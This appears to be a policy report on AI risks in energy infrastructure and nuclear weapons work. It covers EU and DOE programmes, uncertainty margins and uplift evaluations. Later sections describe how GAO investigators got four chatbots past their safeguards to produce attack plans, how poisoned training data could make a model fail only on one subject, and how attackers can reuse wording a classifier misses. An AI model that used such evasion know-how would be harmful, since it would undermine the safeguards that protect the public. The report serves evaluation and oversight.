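The European Union's binding AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its supplier intends it as a "safety component" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity. A large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

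Whether these requirements apply depends largely on what counts as a safety component. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover a demand forecaster. But its explanatory text describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or equipment and are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors. On that reading, a system that detects an overheating transformer would qualify, but a forecaster probably would not. The same text excludes tools used solely for cybersecurity, so an AI intrusion detector could fall outside the requirements even if it wrongly isolates a substation.

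*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. For uses that the Act lists directly, including energy supply, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the rules now start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in service when the rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a grid company that installs a tool in 2027 could use it for years without meeting the new requirements.

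For energy systems, the supplier normally carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. This is less demanding than nuclear licensing, but the supplier must document its evidence, and authorities can ask to see it. An American utility can buy a forecasting tool whose supplier has no such documentation.

### AI-FORTS and Oak Ridge

The Department of Energy is trying to improve the evidence through a research programme called AI-FORTS. *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*, the department's page on the programme, describes it as a partnership between CESER, the national laboratories, universities and utilities. The programme is meant to defend the grid against AI-enabled attacks, and to develop ways to evaluate and stress-test energy systems and keep them operating after an intruder has got in. The page lists no results.

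Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, published on 18 August 2026, describes four projects that Sandia leads:

- CyPhyAI will combine computer-network data with physical measurements to choose responses to an attack, and may carry some of them out automatically.
- CALYPSO will explain the likely cause of a threat to human defenders and state how confident it is.
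- GANDALF will use language models to find anomalies in grid data, and its team will measure how often they invent things.
- STAISYS will attack the AI tools in its simulated energy systems and measure the effects statistically.

These are goals, and the announcement contains no measurements. STAISYS comes closest to what a risk programme needs, because it would test the AI and the energy system together and report the uncertainty. A utility could use such results to compare suppliers if Sandia publishes enough detail.

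CyPhyAI shows why the testing has to come first. Suppose a detector checks the grid once a minute and correctly classifies 95 percent of both attacks and normal data, matching the accuracy DOE claims for another AI-FORTS tool. If ten of the 525,600 minutes in a year contain an attack, the detector will probably catch nine or ten of them, but it will also raise about 26,000 false alarms. An analyst would soon stop reading them, and an automatic system that disconnected equipment at every alarm would do far more damage than most attackers. Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring several signs of an attack before the system acts, but this delays the response and may cause the system to miss some real attacks.

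MeriTalk (2026) reports that the administration's 2027 budget proposal would shift CESER's research funding from traditional cybersecurity towards AI. This shift fits DOE's ambitions better than it fits NERC's findings, which mostly concern passwords, inventories and unencrypted lines.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee takes a broader approach through its Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research, which opened in 2023 to study how adversaries could attack or misuse AI. The centre first worked on cybersecurity, biometrics, geographic data analysis and nuclear nonproliferation, and its early partners included the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security. Some of its methods should carry over to energy, because altered meter data can cause errors in a neural network in much the same way as an altered satellite image. But the centre's researchers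 cannot tell from the AI model alone whether a 5 percent error is harmless or would overload a line. They would need a realistic model of the particular grid, which utilities have good security reasons not to share widely.

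## AI in nuclear weapons design, production and maintenance

The scientists who maintain American nuclear weapons may never know whether an AI tool's assessment was right, because the United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992. A grid operator, by comparison, usually knows by the next evening whether an AI forecast was right. If an AI tool misjudges how a warhead part has aged, the mistake could stay in the stockpile for decades. Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to catch, since few outsiders can check the results.

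### Certifying a warhead without exploding it

The weapons laboratories formally approve, or certify, a new or modified warhead before it enters the stockpile, then reassess each type every year. Technicians at the Pantex plant in Texas take apart a few warheads of each type and look for cracks, corrosion and other signs of age. The military flight-tests copies that cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Scientists in Nevada run underground plutonium experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They use the results, along with records of about 1,000 past explosive tests, to check and adjust their computer simulations.

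The directors of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia then each report in writing on whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and on whether the country needs to resume explosive testing. Los Alamos and Livermore also review each other's work, each using simulation programs it wrote itself. This provides some defence in depth, since a mistake in one laboratory's program is unlikely to appear in the other's.

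### Margins and uncertainties

Scientists at the laboratories summarise much of this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. They identify the conditions that a warhead must meet at each stage of its operation. For each condition, they estimate a margin *M*, the gap between expected performance and the minimum that works, and an uncertainty *U*, how far off their estimate could plausibly be. They then divide *M* by *U*.

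For example, scientists might expect a component to score 110 on a scale where it fails below 100. The margin is 10. If the uncertainty (*U*) is 4, the ratio is 10/4 = 2.5. A ratio above 1 means the component should work even if the estimate is off by the full uncertainty. Scientists want a ratio comfortably above 1 because they may have underestimated *U*.

Now suppose the figure of 110 comes from an AI surrogate instead of the full simulation, and the surrogate could be wrong by 9. If this error is independent of the other uncertainties, the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

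√(4² + 9²) = √97 ≈ 9.8

The ratio falls to 10/9.8, or about 1.0. The component is as good as before, but the laboratory has lost nearly all its grounds for confidence in it. To keep the ratio at 2, the total uncertainty must be at most 5, which limits the surrogate's error to 3.

The ratio is lower if the errors are not independent. A surrogate learns from the simulations, so it may err in the same direction as they do. In the worst case, the uncertainties add up to 13 and the ratio falls below 0.8. The greatest danger is that the scientists don't know about the uncertainty of 9 and report a ratio of 2.5 for a component whose actual ratio might be about 1.

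Such errors are hard to detect because the usual test of a surrogate uses cases that resemble its training data. Developers set aside some of the finished simulations, train the model on the rest and check its answers against the ones set aside. If all the simulations cover parts up to 40 years old, the test does not measure the surrogate's accuracy on a 55-year-old part. If the material weakens slowly for 50 years and then quickly, the surrogate would continue the slow trend and give an answer that looks normal.

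Comparing several surrogates trained on the same simulations helps little, because they may agree to within 1 while all being wrong by 9.

A case can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar measurements in a new way. A simulation with 20 inputs, each either low or high, has 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about a million. A laboratory that can run only 1,000 simulations will cover less than 0.1 percent of them.

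Scientists can measure how far a surrogate's result is from the full simulation's by running the full simulation on the same case. As with power-flow calculations on the grid, they can use surrogates to pick out the cases worth checking, then use the full simulation to produce any number that supports certification. But the full simulation is also an approximation, and its results become less certain as warheads age beyond anything in the test records.

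### What the Genesis Mission asks of AI

Most of NNSA's public plans for AI belong to the Genesis Mission. In February 2026, the Department of Energy published a list of 26 problems for AI to help solve, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). The list has since grown to 33, and FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) names the design of weapon components among the additions. NNSA and the Defense Department will work together on that problem, which covers both conventional and nuclear weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* reports that a 2025 law gave NNSA $115 million towards the Genesis Mission.

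The table combines proposals from two Department of Energy documents, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* (the February list) and *Genesis Mission* (the July list). The right-hand column gives one possible error for each proposal.

| Work | What the department wants AI to do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Component design | Set up simulations, choose useful tests and sort the results | Engineers never look at the case that matters |
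| Production | Spot and correct faults during manufacture | Flawed parts pass |
| Experiments | Plan, schedule and help to run them | A scarce experiment measures the wrong thing |
| Archives | Turn paper reports, photographs and drawings into searchable data | A misread number enters a new simulation |
| Safety paperwork | Read the safety requirements, automate analyses and write work plans | An analysis looks complete but omits a control |

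The production proposal is meant to "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing", the tests that show a part or material is fit for use. By the 3/*n* rule, 60 parts that pass without a failure support a claim that no more than about 5 percent of the batch is bad. With only ten parts, the limit is about 26 percent. If AI monitoring is to make up for the other 50 tests, engineers first need to know how many bad parts it misses. They could find out by running the monitor alongside the full set of tests for a few years before cutting any.

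An AI agent that sets up simulations also has to write code or input files. Programmers can catch ordinary mistakes by running problems with known answers, but they are less likely to notice a mistaken assumption about the problem if the same model wrote both the program and its tests. Similarly, if Los Alamos and Livermore both relied on one model to update their programs, the same error could appear in both, making cross-checks between the laboratories much less reliable.

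The archive project has perhaps the strongest case. The records span more than eighty years and are partly on deteriorating paper, and the people who could explain them are retiring. In February the department asked for quality checks and access controls along with the search tool. Both are necessary. Without quality checks, a scanner that reads 1.5 as 15 could corrupt a simulation as well as a search result.

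The safety proposal was more contentious. In it, the Department of Energy called current policies in high-hazard facilities "mostly well-intended" but incompatible with the urgency of weapons production. It wanted language models and agents to cut planning and documentation time by more than half, with logs of every search and decision, and tools to verify the output. Logs would help an investigator trace how an error arose, but they would not have stopped the wrong leak rate that Sinha Roy and colleagues found in an AI draft at Idaho. Finding that error took a reader who knew the design. The July list has no challenge under this heading. The department may have dropped the work or continued it under another name.

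### Commercial models on classified computers

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to give about 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories access to its models. OpenAI staff with security clearances would review some of the uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, by then on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories share the machine and plan to study the ageing of plutonium, among other subjects.

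On 1 December 2025, NNSA (2025) issued a request for information to companies, universities and think tanks about training data preparation, model development, forms of partnership, and classified systems for building and running AI. Responses were due by 23 January 2026. NNSA said it hoped to develop "self-improving" models for physics and engineering. Self-improvement would complicate certification, because evidence about one version of a model may not apply to the next. Scientists could still use such a model to explore ideas if they froze a version before relying on its numbers.

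On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, developed with Amazon, for storing and processing secret Restricted Data. MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data* reports that the system will connect laboratories, plants and production sites and host the agency's first Genesis work. Designers and factory engineers will be able to use the same tools, but an intruder or a faulty update could also reach more sites than before. The cloud's internal boundaries are therefore as important as its outer one.

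The main public demonstration so far is Aires Tide, a test vehicle, not a weapon, that measures the conditions a weapon would meet in flight. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA administrator Brandon Williams describes how engineers gave their requirements to a commercial frontier model, which produced thousands of design options. Simulations on Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer narrowed these down, and engineers and the model refined the remaining designs over several rounds. People made the final choice, and a factory printed the vehicle in metal.

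NNSA (2026) says that two drops of the Aires Tide vehicle from 32,000 feet in May 2026 succeeded, and that the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Williams instead gives a saving per flight test, perhaps tenfold, on test vehicles that normally cost $1–2 million each. Neither account separates the contribution of AI from that of 3D printing. The success is also weak evidence about AI in warhead design, because engineers could test Aires Tide by dropping it from an aircraft but cannot do an equivalent test of a warhead.

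### Secrets in documents and in model weights

A set of unclassified documents can reveal a secret that none of them contains. Officials call this classification by compilation. For example, someone might work out a secret fact by combining a quantity from a purchase record, a property of a material from a conference paper, and the size of a room from a building plan. Reviewers mostly read documents one at a time. A collection of 10,000 documents has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three, too many for any reviewer to check, but an AI search tool that answers questions from the whole collection can connect information from any of the documents.

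A scientist could accidentally create Restricted Data by asking an AI tool a reasonable question on an unclassified computer. Reviewers could use similar tools to check a collection for dangerous combinations of information before releasing it, but they would have to work on a classified computer because a successful search would produce Restricted Data.

Commercial language models often answer the three weapons laboratories' questions poorly because the models were not trained on the relevant data, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. The laboratories have therefore built a prototype model by federated learning, in which each laboratory trains a copy on its own data and shares only the weights. Software averages the weights and sends the result back for another round of training.

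This keeps the files on site but does not guarantee that their contents stay there. Language models can memorise passages of training text and repeat them in response to certain prompts. People with clearances may normally see only the secrets their jobs require, but a model trained on all the files may reveal those secrets to anyone who can use it. The laboratories signed an agreement on how to transfer weights and manage data. The safest rule is to treat the weights as at least as secret as the most secret document in the training set. If an official later finds that a document should not have been included, deleting the file does not remove its contents from the model, and the laboratory may have to retrain from an earlier copy.

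### Compromised tools and dependence on suppliers

NNSA runs its most sensitive models on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. This helps prevent leaks but does not protect against flaws already in the software when staff install it. Someone who tampered with a model's training data could make it behave normally in most tests but give bad answers on a particular subject. It might recommend a weak material or overlook a certain kind of defect, and the laboratory might assume this was an ordinary mistake.

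The Department of Energy has acknowledged the same difficulty with conventional software. Its July list describes national security systems as depending on outside software "whose behavior cannot be verified". A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a file since the supplier signed it, but not that the supplier's product is sound. The department wants AI agents to help analysts examine such software. This could be valuable if conventional mathematical tools check the agents' conclusions, as the department intends. Without those checks, analysts would approve software by relying on agents that are also hard to understand.

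A supplier can also become unavailable. In March 2026 the Defense Department named Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on the military use of its models. An internal memo gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, as reported by Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. A laboratory that had built its certification work around one company's model would struggle to replace that model in six months. Williams writes that an industry team took most of a year to load a model onto Venado and confirm that it worked securely.

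### Lost expertise

A designer who was 30 at the time of the last explosive test is now 64. Younger designers have learned from simulations, experiments and older colleagues. AI could preserve some of the older designers' experience by making old records easier to find. It could also keep new designers from gaining their own experience if a model does the trial and error that teaches people why designs fail.

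NNSA has already had trouble with lost knowledge. When it needed to make more of a material code-named Fogbank in the 2000s, it found that it had kept few records of the original process and that nearly all the experienced staff had left. GAO reported the resulting delays and costs in 2009. Los Alamos later explained that the original material's properties depended partly on an impurity that the modern process removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, and nobody had written this down, so a search tool could not have found it in the archive.

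Williams writes in War on the Rocks that AI can help NNSA work around a shortage of engineering talent. He also insists that AI should never replace decision-makers' expertise. Both positions can hold only if the laboratories keep training people who can do the work without the model. The laboratories could test this each year by giving a team a design problem to solve without the model and comparing its answer with the model's.

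### Safety criteria and reviews

NNSA can draw on existing nuclear weapons safety standards when it writes safety rules for AI. In 1968, American officials set a public limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation. It must be no more than one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, such as storage and transport, and no more than one in a million in an accident, such as a fire or crash. If 3,700 warheads, about the size of the stockpile in 2023, each exactly met the first limit, the chance of at least one accidental detonation in normal conditions over their lifetimes would be about 4 in a million.

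No testing programme could demonstrate either figure directly. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating the one-in-a-billion limit would take 3 billion trials without a failure. Engineers instead rely on simple physical safety features, whose behaviour they can analyse and test separately. An AI component could hardly serve as one of these features, because nobody can analyse a large neural network in this way. AI can still weaken the features indirectly, for instance by passing a defective part at inspection. It would be reasonable to require a conventional inspection of every part on which the one-in-a-billion figure depends, regardless of any AI tool's result.

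Before staff at a plant such as Pantex begin a new way of assembling or dismantling a warhead, specialists who do not run the operation conduct a nuclear explosive safety review of its steps, tools and possible worker errors. The review covers only the procedure they examined. An AI tool that "continuously" writes new work plans, as the February list proposed, could change the order of steps or bring two jobs into the same room. The plant could limit the tool to sequences that the specialists have already approved. Any new sequence would go back to them for review, which would reduce the time saved.

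NNSA also has programmes to keep saboteurs from corrupting the digital parts of weapons and the equipment used to make and test them. In 2022, GAO found that NNSA had implemented, or begun to implement, most basic cybersecurity practices for the digital systems in weapons, but had no strategy for the cyber risks specific to those systems. It had not fully implemented any of the basic practices for operational technology, which includes factory equipment. Oversight of subcontractors was uneven, and some contractors did not consider it their responsibility. In 2023, GAO reported that NNSA was still at an early stage of listing the systems at risk.

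NNSA may have improved since then, but an AI inspection tool depends on the factory's cameras, controllers and networks, where GAO found the greatest weakness. If NNSA does not know which digital systems it has, it cannot tell which of them supply an AI tool with data.

### Human control of nuclear use

The Defense Department runs nuclear command and control, the network of sensors, communications and people through which a president would receive warning of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. NNSA designs and makes the warheads. Their roles overlap somewhat, because NNSA also develops devices inside warheads that prevent unauthorised use. But an AI model that helps design a test vehicle has no part in a decision to launch.

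The Defense Department's 2022 nuclear review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control that decision. The following month, Congress enacted a statement of policy that AI must not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's order. The provision creates no inspections or penalties.

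Biden's 2024 framework for national security AI went further and prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from this loop. NSPM-11 presumably ended the framework, including this prohibition, along with Biden's memorandum. The policy remains in law, and Williams wrote in September 2026 that only the President can decide to use nuclear weapons, so the principle seems secure in official statements.

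The word "informing" in the 2022 review is harder to apply. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to a warning, and an AI tool takes one minute to assess it, but analysts would need an hour to check the assessment. An officer who reads the assessment and passes it on is in the loop but can add little judgement.

### Fail-safe reviews and the case for speed

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that a rule about human control is not enough when AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. It calls for every country with nuclear weapons to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are periodic, independent examinations of nuclear and related systems to protect them against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Congress required a US review in its defence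 act for fiscal year 2022.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines assumptions behind older reviews, including that engineers can adequately test a system and that it will mostly behave as designed. It also points out that the people who build frontier models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A joint review would at least bring both groups together. It could also find a dependence shared across departments that separate inspections would miss, such as a warning system and a laboratory relying on the same commercial model.

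Periodic reviews offer little protection when tools change every few months. If a review takes place every five years and suppliers update their models twice a year, reviewers will see one version in ten. They would do better to set rules for changes, such as which updates require a new examination, than to approve particular models. Secrecy will also limit what the public learns, although a government could publish how many recommendations the reviewers have made and how many it has accepted.

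Supporters of faster adoption consider delay the greater risk. Williams argues in War on the Rocks that the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, and that the ability to produce tailored weapons quickly would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with new weapons. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, he adds that industry now spends far more on AI than the government does, so NNSA can no longer take five to seven years to buy a system that would be outdated when it arrived.

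His point about purchasing is persuasive. Old software has security flaws too, and waiting seven years for a tool makes a laboratory no safer unless someone tests it during that time. The claim about deterrence is much less certain, because a rival could respond to faster American production by speeding up its own. War on the Rocks published no evidence for either outcome.

Speed is also easier to justify for some tasks than for others. People will usually discover an archive search tool's mistake when they read the document, or a mistake in a test vehicle's design when they fly the vehicle. Speed is hardest to justify for new warheads. The July list sets a goal of cutting the development time for weapon components and systems, including certification, from years to months. But the further a new design moves from those the country tested before 1992, the less useful the old data are for finding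 errors in a surrogate or a simulation.

Designers could compensate for the added uncertainty with larger margins. In the earlier example, where the surrogate raised the uncertainty from 4 to 9.8, they would need a margin of about 25 instead of 10 to restore the ratio of 2.5. But an AI model told to make a component lighter or cheaper will tend to use up whatever margin is available, unless the engineers set a minimum first.

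## Testing what AI models could give an attacker

Weapons laboratories cannot control what outsiders ask public chatbots, so government testers and AI companies try to find out how much a frontier model would help someone acquire a nuclear weapon or black out a city. Most of their nuclear results are secret. In November 2026, GAO published covert tests in which two chatbots helped plan attacks on the electricity grid, but it did not measure how much harder the planning would have been without the chatbots.

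### How evaluators measure uplift

An evaluator starts by choosing an adversary and a goal, because the same model can help some people much more than others. A graduate student working alone might learn a lot from a chatbot about handling radioactive material. A government with its own enrichment plant already employs people who know more than the chatbot, though they might save time by using it to write simulation code.

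The evaluator then needs a baseline, which is what similar people can achieve in the same time with a search engine and a library.

Next, the evaluator tests the public version of the model, with its safeguards, to see what an ordinary user can get today. If the developer agrees, the evaluator also tests the model without safeguards, to see what someone could get by defeating them, or by stealing the model's weights and training it not to refuse.

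Nobody can let volunteers build a weapon, so they carry out a harmless task that takes similar skills, or write a plan for experts to grade. The graders should not know which volunteers had the model. An invented study with 100 volunteers in each group might produce these results:

| What the volunteers could use | Successful plans | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 10 | |
| Search engine and the public model | 12 | 2 points |
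| Search engine and the model without safeguards | 25 | 15 points |

An evaluator who tested only the public model would conclude that it was nearly harmless, which is true only while the safeguards hold.

Chance could also explain part of these differences. With 100 people in each group, the 95 percent range for the 15-point uplift runs from about 5 to 25 points. With 20 people in each group and the same success rates, it runs from about −8 to 38, so the study could not show that the model helped.

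Testing the model directly is cheaper than recruiting volunteers, but it measures what the model knows rather than how much it helps people (its uplift). A model might answer 90 percent of the questions in a reactor physics exam and still add little if the volunteers could have found the same answers in an afternoon. A model with a lower score might add more if it is good at spotting mistakes in a user's plan, which a textbook can't do. A model can also make people less successful, for example by giving a confident wrong answer that sets them back a month.

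### Secret answers and scarce material

The correct answers about nuclear weapons are Restricted Data, which limits who can grade a model and what the graders can tell its developer. A grader who told an uncleared engineer that a model's answer about a warhead was right would be confirming a secret. The developer may therefore learn that a model did worse than the previous one in a broad subject, but not which answers caused the concern.

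The public learns even less. Developers usually publish a "system card" that describes how they tested a new model. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that it relied on NNSA for nuclear testing, ran no such tests itself and did not publish the results. NNSA gave the company only high-level measurements and guidance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed nuclear and radiological risk as a subject for research, not as a category for which the company sets capability thresholds.

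An attacker who gets a good answer from a model is also still far from having a weapon. Enriching uranium takes an industrial plant full of precisely made machines. Plutonium forms in a reactor, and workers behind heavy shielding have to separate it from intensely radioactive fuel. No model can supply the material or the buildings, and a large purchase of equipment may attract the attention of customs officers and intelligence agencies.

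These obstacles keep the total risk low, but better knowledge still raises it. Suppose a group has a 1 in 10 chance of solving the technical problems and a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining the material. If the two are independent, its chance of doing both is 1 in 10,000. If a model raises its chance of solving the technical problems to 1 in 2, its chance of doing both becomes 1 in 2,000, five times what it was. To offset the change, governments would have to reduce its chance of obtaining the material to 1 in 5,000.

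Getting the material is a much smaller obstacle for a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives and produces no nuclear explosion, than for a nuclear weapon. Hospitals and factories use suitable radioactive sources. *Investigative Operations*, GAO testimony from 2007, describes investigators using counterfeit documents to carry such material across the northern and southern US borders. Border checks have changed since then, but evaluators should still assess radiological and nuclear weapons separately.

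### NNSA and Claude

NNSA's best-known tests are of Anthropic's Claude models. The two organizations began working together in April 2024, and by November NNSA experts were red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic working with US Department of Energy's nuclear specialists* (2024).

After a year of red-teaming in a secure environment, NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and potentially harmful ones. NNSA could not share classified information, so it wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic could receive. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To protect its users' conversations, it generated artificial prompts for testing, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly,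 and the two sides repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. Anthropic took the absence of false positives as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate teaching, medicine and research.

The published figures also imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier's only errors were missed harmful prompts, so the 5.2 percent of harmful prompts that it missed are the same prompts as the 3.8 percent of all prompts that it got wrong (0.038/0.052 ≈ 0.73). If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. By the 3/*n* rule, a classifier that flags none of 80 harmless prompts could still have a false-flag rate of almost 4 percent on similar ones. The true rate for all of Claude's traffic is probably far lower, since most people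 ask about things like recipes and homework, which are easy to tell from weapons work. But demonstrating a rate of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 representative harmless prompts without a false flag.

Real conversations were harder to classify than the artificial prompts. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence that the classifier works than its results on the artificial prompts, though Anthropic gave no error rates for real use.

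When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, the company was running it on only part of Claude's traffic. If a classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful requests it screens but screens only a tenth of them, it catches 9.5 percent overall. Anthropic also offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

NNSA is now paying for better testing equipment. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* lists a $28.4 million investment in NNSA that began in December 2025. The project description says the agency's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The money must also pay for wildfire mapping and for software that assesses radiological accidents, and the fund does not publish each project's share. NNSA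 had committed $7.8 million (27 percent of the total).

Other parts of the government also test unreleased models. Rozen and Godoy report in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the Trump administration extended a programme of risk assessments by government scientists to models from Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft.

### One harmful request in a million

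As with an attack detector on the grid, most of a classifier's flags will be false when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in a million is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. For 20 million requests, the results would be roughly as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful requests | 19 | 1 |
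| 19,999,980 harmless requests | 20,000 | 19,979,980 |

Of 20,019 flags, 19 are right, or about one in 1,050. Checking them all at five minutes each would take a reviewer nearly 1,700 hours.

Catching more of the harmful requests would hardly change this. Even if every harmful request were caught, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. Lowering the false-flag rate to 0.01 percent would help much more, making one flag in 106 correct.

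A second check also helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it keeps 90 percent of the correct flags and removes 99 percent of the false ones. About 17 correct and 200 false flags remain, so one in 13 is correct, and a small team could review them. But the two checks together miss three harmful requests instead of one. If both checks react to the same words, the second will remove far fewer false flags.

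A flag alone is therefore a poor reason to suspend an account or call the police. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that companies struggle to tell genuine nuclear researchers from people who want to build a bomb. A user's other conversations may help tell them apart, because someone with ten flags on related subjects is much more likely to be dangerous than someone with one.

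The 95 percent figure also needs careful interpretation because an attacker's attempts are not independent. Someone who finds wording that the classifier misses can keep using it. The chance of making five attempts without triggering a flag can therefore be higher than 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million, which assumes independent attempts.

### GAO's covert tests

At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, GAO tested whether safeguards would stop a person determined to misuse a chatbot. In spring 2026, investigators posing as ordinary users tried the four most used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario with a bomb in a city and two to an attack on the electricity grid. GAO has not disclosed which platforms received which scenario, what prompts its staff used, or how they got past the safeguards.

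All four platforms at some stage refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but each eventually supplied information that could help an attacker. In the grid scenario, both platforms tested named specific substations and a method of attack, and one also suggested a season for it. Each test took less than 12 hours.

GAO's staff checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable, though they did not carry out every step. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the staff found some errors, including misplaced roads and walls missing from a plan. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's information technology audits, told Cybernews that the grid plans had some flaws, while the bomb plans contained no invented facts (Cybernews' *Government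 investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*).

MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing platforms. One success is enough to show that someone can get past a safeguard, but the tests are weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed. Even if the two grid tests had been independent random trials, two successes would show with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate was above 22 percent. The tests were not random, since professional investigators conducted them and could keep trying for hours.

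Anthropic raised a more serious objection. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), it said that GAO had no baseline without AI and so had not measured uplift. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but considered measuring time saved to be outside the study's scope. Yet GAO wrote in its summary that the platforms turned existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The tests could not support this claim about uplift because they included no group planning without AI.

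OpenAI asked which details came from ChatGPT and which from the investigators. The distinction matters because, as MeriTalk reports, the investigators assembled the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience. Someone without that experience might not have noticed which answers were wrong or what was missing.

OpenAI also reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its policies. By that count, more than 99 percent were acceptable, but GAO still got what it wanted. A developer that reports only the share of bad responses can therefore give a misleading impression of safety. The relevant figure for an attacker is the chance of getting enough help over a series of attempts.

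When OpenAI repeated the requests with its newer GPT-6 Astra, the model refused those that had led to the three bad responses. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the check itself, and an actual attacker would change the requests after a refusal. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said they had since improved their products. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, also said it treats paid American accounts like GAO's as less risky than free or foreign ones. Payment records might help police trace a user later, but they did not stop GAO from getting the information.

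Detection afterwards was also unreliable. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the test was over. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and IBTimes UK reports that GAO could not tell whether these were safety measures or faults. A suspension would do little to help a power company unless somebody also warned it that a user had been asking about its substations.

### Cyber tests and attacks on energy companies

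Evaluators can test hacking more realistically than weapons design, because an attack on a simulated network has a clear result and harms nobody. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has built such networks for AI agents to attack. One imitates a company's office network and takes 32 steps to break into completely. In another, an attacker can reach industrial control equipment in seven steps, the kind of operational technology that runs a power station or a factory.

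In results published in March 2026, the best models completed fewer than two of the seven industrial steps on average. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole office attack in three of ten attempts but failed on the industrial network. It got stuck among the ordinary computers that lead to the control equipment, so the test showed little about how well it could attack the equipment itself. In May, the institute reported that a newer version of the model had completed the industrial attack in some attempts. A utility that based its risk assessment on the March figures would have needed to revise it within about two months.

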